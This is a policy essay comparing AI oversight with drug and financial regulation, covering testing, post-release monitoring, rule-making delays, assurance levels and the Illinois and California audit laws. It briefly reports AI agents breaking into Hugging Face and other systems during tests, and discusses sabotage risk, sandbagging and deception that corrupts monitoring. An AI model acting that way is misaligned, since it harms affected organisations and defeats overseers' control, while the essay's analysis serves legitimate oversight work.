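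The premise about risks that appear only after deployment is therefore only partly right. Medicines also have such risks, and regulators miss many of them. But much of what drug trials miss is missed because they enrol too few people, and the rule of three shows roughly how rare a harm has to be to escape notice. No such formula exists for most of the ways AI testing fails, and Carpenter and Ezell described how difficult it is to measure AI's risks at all. The contrast with finance is weaker, because financial auditors also examine people who know they are being checked and can change what they do afterwards.

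### Harm during the tests

Testing can itself cause harm, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into outside organizations' systems. The companies were running these models themselves, so an inspector who waited for a product release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

Drug trials also hurt people before a product is approved, but the FDA reviews the plan before the first volunteer takes a dose, and the volunteers, unlike Hugging Face, have agreed to the risk. No regulator has to approve a dangerous AI test in advance, although a reviewer's questions would be fairly ordinary, such as whether the test computers can reach the internet, who is watching, and how quickly they can stop the model.

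A test with real internet connections gives better evidence of how a model would behave in use than a test inside a sealed copy of the internet, which the model may be more likely to recognize as artificial. But real connections also allow more damage if something goes wrong, so evaluators who make tests more realistic to avoid recognition also need better containment.

Internal deployment carries the same risk for longer, since a company may use a model to write its software or run experiments well before offering it to customers. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring mattered whether or not the public could use the agents. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, how it protects them from theft and how it makes decisions about safety.

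Outside oversight of what companies do internally is clearly weaker in AI than in the older sectors. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to give an experimental medicine to anyone, including its own staff. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts as a whole, including dealings that customers don't see. An AI company can use a new model internally without asking anyone's permission, and outsiders may not learn of it.

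### Watching for harm after release

Tests before release miss many harms, so oversight depends greatly on who notices them afterwards. Drug regulators rely heavily on harm reports, despite the gaps that NCATS warned about.

These reports work best for harms that rarely happen without a drug. The FDA gives severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, as examples. Even a few well-documented cases are a warning sign, because almost none would occur by chance. A sudden death in a patient with heart disease is much harder to interpret, since such patients often die suddenly anyway. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a drug makes such deaths more common.

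The same distinction should apply to reports about AI. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers leaves a fairly distinctive trail, and one report may be enough to start an investigation. But a fraudulent email written by an AI looks much like any other fraudulent email. If a chatbot made lonely people slightly lonelier, individual reports wouldn't show it, just as a single heart attack doesn't show whether a drug caused it.

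Drug regulators can also demand more than reports. Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the EU medicines they studied came with plans for additional safety monitoring, some of it as a condition of approval. The American record is weaker because companies there have often been late with the studies they promised.

AI has less of this machinery. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents, though the FRONTIER Act would. For now, the federal government depends largely on companies to disclose them voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. A company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet.

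On the other hand, an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and answer, while a drug maker isn't present when a patient swallows a pill. Suppose again that a system harms one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. If the developer checked a random 1% of users, or 12 million people, it could expect 12 victims in that group in the first week. Drug safety problems, by contrast, typically took years to produce a public warning.

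The developer would still have to recognize those 12 cases. Suppose an automated monitor caught all of them but also raised a false alarm for one harmless user in every 10,000. It would produce about 1,200 false alarms a week, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The company's staff would have to read every flagged conversation, which many users would not want.

People may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Vadlamani and colleagues recall a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica, a news organization, argued that the program discriminated because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending whatever a defendant's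 race. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a statistical approach to auditing systems in use. An auditor would set a measurable limit, such as no more than one answer in 100,000 revealing private information, then keep sampling the system's answers to estimate the probability that it has exceeded that limit. This would suit harms that are frequent and easy to define. For a rare catastrophe, the rule of three would again limit what the auditor could infer from the sample, and even one violation might be unacceptable.

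Much of the technology for watching models in use already exists. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor models, verify what they are doing or enforce limits on them, and rates 15 as based on technology already in commercial use. One method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods, agreeing exactly on five and giving slightly more cautious ratings to the other two. Ansari also cautions that an available method may not be good enough for a regulator to rely on.

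These methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a technically capable government running a model itself. They also only partly cover models that anyone can download, because the original developer no longer sees the requests and users can train away the built-in safeguards. Some researchers want the companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, much as banks must. This is easier for a large training run, which has one identifiable customer, than for millions of small requests that other programs send automatically.

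A developer that finds a problem can often correct it faster than a drug maker could. Nobody can change a molecule that patients are already taking, so regulators mostly add warnings. Anthropic, for example, had a filter against Amazon's jailbreak within 18 days. But a filter protects only the copies the developer controls, and each correction changes the system the auditors examined.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They propose continuous automated checks on the parts of a system that change quickly, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and slower periodic assessments of a company's management and safety culture. By contrast, a drug's approval normally stands until the regulator acts against it, which is reasonable for a product that stays the same.

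## Can rules and audits keep up with the technology?

Rules for AI have so far arrived about as quickly as the rules for medicines and company accounts once did, and in some ways more quickly. They can still come late, because a frontier model, unlike a medicine, changes while regulators work. To compare the sectors fairly, we have to look separately at how long it takes to make, apply and correct a rule.

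### Making a rule

American drug law advanced mainly after disasters. The 1906 law banned interstate trade in mislabelled and adulterated medicines, as Agres recounts in *100 Years*, but it didn't require companies to show that a drug was safe. By 1933 the FDA considered the law obsolete. The first bill to replace it reached the Senate that year and started what the FDA calls a five-year legislative battle.

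A mass poisoning in 1937 ended the battle over a stronger drug law. A new medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained the toxic solvent diethylene glycol, killed 107 people. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that its maker had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol. President Roosevelt signed the stronger law in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths.

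A disaster can push through a bill written for another reason, as also happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill made little progress until the press reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed the bill within three months. Its best-known requirement was proof that a drug works, although thalidomide's main fault was that it was unsafe.

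Company audits followed a similar path. After the stock market crash of 1929, a 1933 law required companies selling new securities to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. A 1934 law created the SEC and extended regular reporting to companies whose shares were already trading. The accounting profession then largely regulated itself until 2002, when Congress created the PCAOB about eight months after Enron collapsed.

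After a law passes, regulators often still have to write the detailed rules, which can take years. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required financial regulators to write hundreds of them, many with deadlines. Three years later, the law firm Davis Polk found that regulators had missed more than 60% of the deadlines that had passed. The SEC took until 2022 to adopt one of the rules, which requires listed companies to take back executives' bonuses if the accounts behind them prove wrong.

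The European Union's AI Act has been slow both to cover new technology and to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies had asked for a pause. The postponement didn't affect the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

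American states have mostly allowed a year or two between signing an AI law and enforcing its main duties. California is trying to shorten the wait. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, and nine days later ordered officials to do some of the work about a year earlier than planned, according to Mondaq (2026). They must publish criteria for independent verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and open a registry of AI auditors by December 1, 2027, though auditors don't have to register until 2029.

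| Rule | Law signed or in force | Main duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs: proof of safety before sale | June 1938 | June 1938 | None |
| US company audits: public inspection of auditors | July 2002 | 2003, with limited inspections | About a year |
| EU: high-risk uses of AI | August 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3 to 4 years |
| New York: frontier AI developers | December 2025 | January 2027 | About a year |
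| Illinois: audits of frontier developers | July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months |
| California: compulsory registration of AI auditors | September 2026 | January 2029 | Over 2 years |

AI regulation has developed faster than drug and financial regulation did, if the older sectors are timed from their first laws. The United States introduced approval of drugs before sale 32 years after its 1906 drug law, and a public inspector of auditors 68 years after creating the SEC. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within four years the EU and three large American states had passed laws on advanced AI. They acted before AI had caused a disaster like Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they could borrow institutions that the older sectors had to invent. However, Congress had not passed a comparable federal law, so American developers outside those states' reach had few duties.

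### Applying a rule

Legislators tried to speed up drug reviews with a 1992 law on industry fees. Under the law, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, which is now six months for urgent drugs and ten months for most others. If the FDA missed its targets too often, it risked losing the fees that paid many of its reviewers.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that review deadlines led the FDA to bunch its approvals of urgent drugs in the sixth month. A drug still under review in that month was about eight times as likely to be approved as one in its fourth month. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold, probably because a late drug no longer counted towards the target. Before 1992 there was no peak at six months.

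Rushed decisions might also be worse. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote about an FDA for AI, tested this with his colleagues Zucker and Avorn. They counted a drug as having severe safety problems if it later left the market or received a boxed warning. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved within two months of the deadline had such problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

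The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's own records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. That is only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections cut the ratio between the percentages from nearly five to three.

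The 2012 study used more data and allowed for differences such as the disease a drug treats and how many similar drugs already existed. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers short of time may neglect the last steps, such as discussing the label and planning how to manage a drug's risks.

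Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered errors in the data, added other possible explanations and found no statistically significant effect. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the small number of withdrawals does make the estimates fragile.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines an informal deadline, the end of the year. About 20% of drug approvals come in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. The paper found that these drugs had more safety problems later, which it attributes to regulators trying to finish pending work before the year ends. This makes it harder to blame Carpenter's results entirely on one dataset.

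Deadlines clearly change when the FDA decides, and they probably make some decisions worse, though nobody knows by how much. They may still be worth having, because patients gain when an effective drug arrives a year earlier. None of these studies compares that gain with the harm from worse decisions.

Accelerated approval carries a different risk because it lets a company sell a drug before confirming its benefit. The inspector general of the US health department examined 278 such approvals made between 1992 and 2021. For 104 of them, confirmatory trials were unfinished, and 35 of those were past a planned completion date, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Four were more than five years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials, according to CenterWatch's *New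 Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

The inspector general's count leaves out trials that finished late. A study described by HCPLive included them and found 54 late trials. By September 2021, half of these had finished, typically a year after the deadline, while 24 were still incomplete and typically 1.8 years overdue. Among trials for cancer drugs, which make up most accelerated approvals, 46% were late, compared with 93% of the few trials for other diseases.

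The record for some newer drugs is better but still mixed. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* followed 52 accelerated approvals of drugs that the FDA considered especially promising. By January 2024, companies had met half of the requirements for confirmatory studies, typically in a little over two years. Five studies were behind schedule and seven hadn't begun.

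AI has almost no delay of this kind, because developers can release a model whether or not evaluators have finished. American drug law once had a similar default. Under the 1938 law, an application was approved automatically if the FDA didn't act in time. Kelsey held up thalidomide only by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period. Today, if an FDA reviewer misses a deadline, the agency may lose money, but the drug stays off the market. For a legislature that wants AI audits to be quick but not rushed, the consequence of missing a deadline may matter more than the deadline's length.

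### Correcting a rule

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the FDA was overseeing confirmatory trials too loosely. Concern grew in 2021, when the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a disputed drug for Alzheimer's disease. Congress changed the law in December 2022, 13 years after the warning. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress every six months, according to RAPS.

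The change should help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had started them before accelerated approval. This may be partly because better-prepared companies start early, but a trial that is already recruiting patients also has a head start.

Congress corrected a comparable weakness in financial auditing faster. In 2000 the SEC proposed to bar accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, but it settled for a weaker rule after the firms and their allies in Congress objected. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress imposed much of what the SEC had first proposed. Without the scandal, the weaker rule might have lasted much longer.

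Laws that use the computing power spent on training to decide which AI models they cover are a good test of whether rules can keep up with the technology. As Ansari describes, a model can make up for less training by computing for longer at each use. This weakness was visible by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. The EU's training threshold was still the same in 2026. The European Commission may also designate a less heavily trained model as a systemic risk, which makes the flaw less serious than it would be under a fixed cut-off, but officials have to notice the model first.

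So far this correction has taken about as long as the one in finance, and it is unfinished. One case per sector is too few to show which sector is slowest, but the cases suggest that officials often know about a weakness for years and act only when an incident forces them to.

Such an incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable (2026) connects California's order of September 18 with that attack and other recent incidents. Two months is a fast response, but the order gave developers no new duties. It asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether to require auditors inside AI companies, outside checks of their safety filings, and an independently tested "kill switch" to shut a model down. Legislators would then have to turn any recommendations into law.

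### How far AI moves in 18 months

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI law in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, an ordinary wait of about 18 months.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can handle. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

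If the length doubles every *d* months, then over 18 months it grows by a factor of 2^(18/d):

- At four months per doubling, there are 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, so the length grows about 23-fold.
- At seven months per doubling, there are 18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6 doublings, so it grows about sixfold.

Suppose the best model when the law was signed could handle tasks of 16 hours, or two working days. By the first audits, its successors could handle tasks of about nine working weeks on the faster trend, or two and a half on the slower one. Either way, the auditors would face systems that can do much more on their own than any the legislators had seen.

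These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the starting point is uncertain. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. An error of that size amounts to less than six weeks of progress at four months per doubling. Whether the doubling time is four or seven months matters far more, and either trend could slow down. Success on half of a set of tidy software tasks may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

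A model that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. It might work unaided for nine weeks and be no better at designing a toxin, while a modest improvement in one field could create a new risk. The calculation shows only that by 2028, a test written in 2026 may be too easy or aimed at the wrong behaviour.

Drug regulators rarely face this problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that even drug development changes little from year to year. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that finance is closer to AI. But a bank usually changes its position within kinds of business that supervisors already know, whereas a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

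### Overseeing companies instead of models

Some rules can change more slowly than the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers regulate large AI developers as companies and apply the rules to whatever those companies build. A law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Legislators need no technical training to understand a spending threshold, and the list of companies that can spend that much changes slowly, while models change every few months.

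A spending threshold would avoid many of the disputes over counting calculations. Developers often train models on text that other models have written, and states could disagree about whether to count the computing power used to write it. They could also disagree about whether to count calculations wasted when a training run fails and has to restart. Companies could arrange their training to stay just under a computing threshold. A law could instead cover only models that have shown dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

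Company rules also cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass its own test, but the two together could be dangerous. Another developer might fail to vet its staff or to protect a valuable training method from spies.

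Rules that apply to companies would also spare auditors from deciding when an altered model counts as new. A developer could report at regular intervals on new abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. An auditor could then check whether the developer looked hard enough and followed its own procedures. Those checks would still make sense in 2028, even if the tests used in 2026 were outdated by then.

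Finance offers a precedent for regulating AI developers as companies. American law regulates many banks and insurers this way, with stricter rules for the larger ones, while drug law applies mainly to each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which seldom happens to a pill after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system resembles the bank product because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work to defend it against new attacks.

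Before 2008, much of the risky lending and borrowing took place at firms that weren't banks and so escaped the rules for banks. AI developers might similarly try to escape regulation by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They also argue that this would be easy to spot, since there are only five to ten American developers at the frontier.

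Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about small developers. If a company well behind the frontier could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule that applies only to the biggest spenders would not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest that society would need better defences against misuse, and that frontier developers would still need special oversight because their models would carry the newest risks.

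Caputo (2025) raises a related doubt in a working draft, citing growing evidence that progress through ever bigger training runs is ending. If clever methods came to matter more than money, high spending would be a poorer sign of who is building the most dangerous systems. This would affect a spending threshold less than a training threshold, because a spending threshold can also count money spent on research and on running models, but it still depends on the frontier being expensive.

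Company rules also leave the hardest technical question open. A law can tell a developer to manage its risks without saying how much testing is enough, and the answer has to change as models improve. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to build some of that change into the rules. Since the 2008 crisis, banks have had to hold larger financial reserves when their business is riskier, and Mehta wants AI companies to add safeguards in the same way. One measure would count the hours that testers spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access:

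weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Access would count as 1 for testers who can examine the model's weights and internal workings, and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. A fully independent team that worked for 100 hours would earn the developer 100 weighted hours with full access, but only 20 if it could only send questions. Models that had received little testing would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on which tools they may use. Requirements would tighten as a company's models became more powerful, without a new law each time, and the company would have a reason to give outsiders better access.

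The weights are placeholders, as Mehta says, and somebody would have to keep them up to date. Mehta wants to review AI's progress over periods of weeks to a few quarters, because banking's multi-year cycles would be too slow. He also wants certain test results to trigger tighter controls at once. For that, regulators would need reliable tests and enough staff to act on the results, which they mostly lack today.

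Even a well-designed rule for companies can weaken when politics changes. After 2008, American regulators gained the power to designate large financial firms outside banking for stricter supervision. They tightened the designation process in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

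## What practice exists for auditing large AI systems

Some AI systems now have a settled auditing practice, although people who think AI governance is especially exposed to capture and delay argue that none exists. New York City has required employers to audit their hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year. Legislators didn't have frontier models in mind when they wrote these laws, but both laws show what companies and auditors do when an audit becomes compulsory.

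### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares the groups:

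impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software sends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women to the next round, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant might sue under other laws.

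The method is settled, in that two honest auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. But it leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't show whether the software picks good employees.

Few employers seem to publish these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that disliked its audit results could decide afterwards that the law did not apply.

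Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime, partly because it was vague about which software it covered and who counted as an independent auditor.

The city has also enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, so a large employer has little to fear even if the department catches it. By contrast, a listed company that fails to file audited accounts can be removed from the stock exchange.

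### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act has much stronger penalties. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Google Search. Each must assess the risks its service creates, such as recommending illegal content or harming children, and take steps to reduce them. Every year, an independent auditor that the platform chooses and pays must check whether the platform has met these and other duties.

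The Act borrows several safeguards from financial auditing. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and a platform must change its auditor after ten years. The auditor has a right to see relevant data and enter the premises. If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't.

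The first reports appeared in late 2024. Most platforms had hired a large accounting firm, though X used the consultancy FTI Consulting and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, which specializes in AI governance. Most of the overall opinions were negative, but one failed duty is enough for a negative opinion. A platform that broke a minor reporting rule could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored its effects on children.

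Researchers had two main complaints about these reports. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, often the ones outsiders most wanted to know about. Auditors also had to develop many of their own criteria, because the Act doesn't say how good a risk assessment has to be. It is easier to confirm that a platform has written an assessment than to show that the assessment has missed something.

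The European audits became a working practice within about two years of the duties taking effect, with professional auditors, legal access and published opinions. They are weakest where an auditor has to judge how well a company understands a new kind of risk, and a frontier AI audit would consist largely of such judgements.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a frontier model can range from three weeks of testing to years of unrestricted inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on a given audit. Accountants draw a similar distinction between "limited" assurance and the "reasonable" assurance that a clean opinion on annual accounts gives.

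| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
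| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training records, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, and a full account of computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
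| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus the hardware and short-notice visits to facilities | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost figures are loose guesses. Their sample conclusions show how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had not carried out any large training runs in secret. An AAL-4 audit would have to convince somebody who expected the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking an agreement between the United States and China.

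In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. They tested a model once, and developers often changed it afterwards without inviting them back. Few evaluators looked at how a company made safety decisions, and some system cards didn't name the outside testers. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

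METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is one of the first assessments placed at AAL-1. Anthropic's report, published in October 2025, argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the people who used or supervised it. METR read non-public material, agreed with the overall conclusion and disputed some of the reasoning. The review provided a check from outside the company, but it covered only one model and relied heavily on what Anthropic told METR, so it couldn't rule out problems elsewhere in the company.

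AAL-2 would require reviewers to spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, looking for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and interviewing staff about whether the company did what its policies required. Brundage and colleagues thought this would be possible by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Apollo's stay in OpenAI's pilot is long enough for AAL-2, but the pilot does not cover the company's own safety commitments.

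AAL-3 is much harder because the auditor has to prove that the developer left nothing out. Suppose a developer's reported training runs account for 90% of the computing power it owns. The other 10% could have stood idle, gone on failed experiments or trained an undisclosed model. To tell these apart, an auditor would need a complete record of what the chips did and some assurance that nobody had altered it. The tools for this are immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets evaluators test a model while each side keeps its secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

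Financial auditors also struggle to detect determined fraud. People tend to believe that a clean audit opinion guarantees honest accounts, but auditors promise less than that, and accountants call this difference the expectations gap. Still, a financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much money a client has. This check isn't perfect. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after its auditor had for years missed that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. An AI auditor has no equally routine way to ask an outsider what a company has trained.

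### How an accurate audit can mislead

Even a careful audit can mislead readers who take a finding about one part of a company as a verdict on the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common ways to make it.

An auditor may examine a developer's best-known model and miss a riskier one that staff use internally with wider permissions. The auditor may also test a model under settings that the developer later changes, for example by relaxing a filter.

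An AI system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still help if somebody splits the task across several conversations or builds the model into an agent that works through many steps. Conversely, a system that uses a dangerous model may be fairly safe if it has strong controls.

Finally, a company might protect its public service but leave its research computers poorly secured. A thief who copied a model's weights from those computers could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

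Auditing the whole company would avoid many of these mistakes, and some of the methods are old. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up internal audit teams that report to the board, as most listed companies have. It compares three kinds of audit. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, can use ordinary computer-security skills. Audits of governance, such as who may stop a release, are the cheapest and stay accurate longest because these arrangements rarely change.

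AI auditing is therefore most settled where it borrows from ordinary corporate auditing, and least settled in judging what a model might do. An accounting firm knows how to check that a safety committee met and that managers followed its decision, but it doesn't know whether the tests the committee reviewed were good enough, and often nobody else does either.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, applies these audits to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, such a company will have to do four things:

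1. Write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it handles models used internally.
2. Follow the plan, and publish a report with each new model.
3. Hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met these duties.
4. Publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, and send the copy to the state.

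A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Slower harms, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, fall outside the audit, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover them.

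The audit mainly assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, and much of that depends on the company's own plan. A company with an undemanding plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The law limits this a little by requiring the plan to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, and by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail. But no official has to approve the plan, and the law doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

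The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, without redactions, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. These rules could protect valuable secrets, but they would make it difficult for anyone to check the auditor's work later. PCAOB inspectors, for example, rely on an accounting firm's working papers to check its audits. The Act doesn't expressly let auditors interview employees or run their own tests, though a court might read those powers into the right to materials, or a good contract might grant them. The Act protects employees who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger, but the auditor isn't on that list.

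State officials may see less than the auditor does, because the Act entitles them only to a redacted report. But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes.

The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. It is unclear whether the ban would exclude Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and the term may cover owning part of the other company but not a partnership.

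The Act also gives little detail on who is qualified to be an auditor. During the debate, the Republican leader in the state senate said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added more detail, and the final text requires "demonstrated competence", experience of working with people who understand frontier model safety, and audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants developed those standards mainly for financial statements, so the standards cover how to gather and document evidence but not how to test a model. After the changes, TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

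In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski note that the Act creates no licence for auditors and no board to discipline them. They co-founded an AI assurance company that would gain from a formal auditing profession, but the text of the Act supports their point. It sets fines for developers but none for an auditor who signs a careless report.

Those fines are also small. A company that skips its audit faces at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A fine of 6%, the maximum under the Digital Services Act, would be $30 million. A well-known developer would probably still get the audit, because skipping it would be embarrassing,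 but it might well pay a fine to keep a damaging fact out of the published report.

### California regulates the auditors

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois. Its two laws of September 2026 set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

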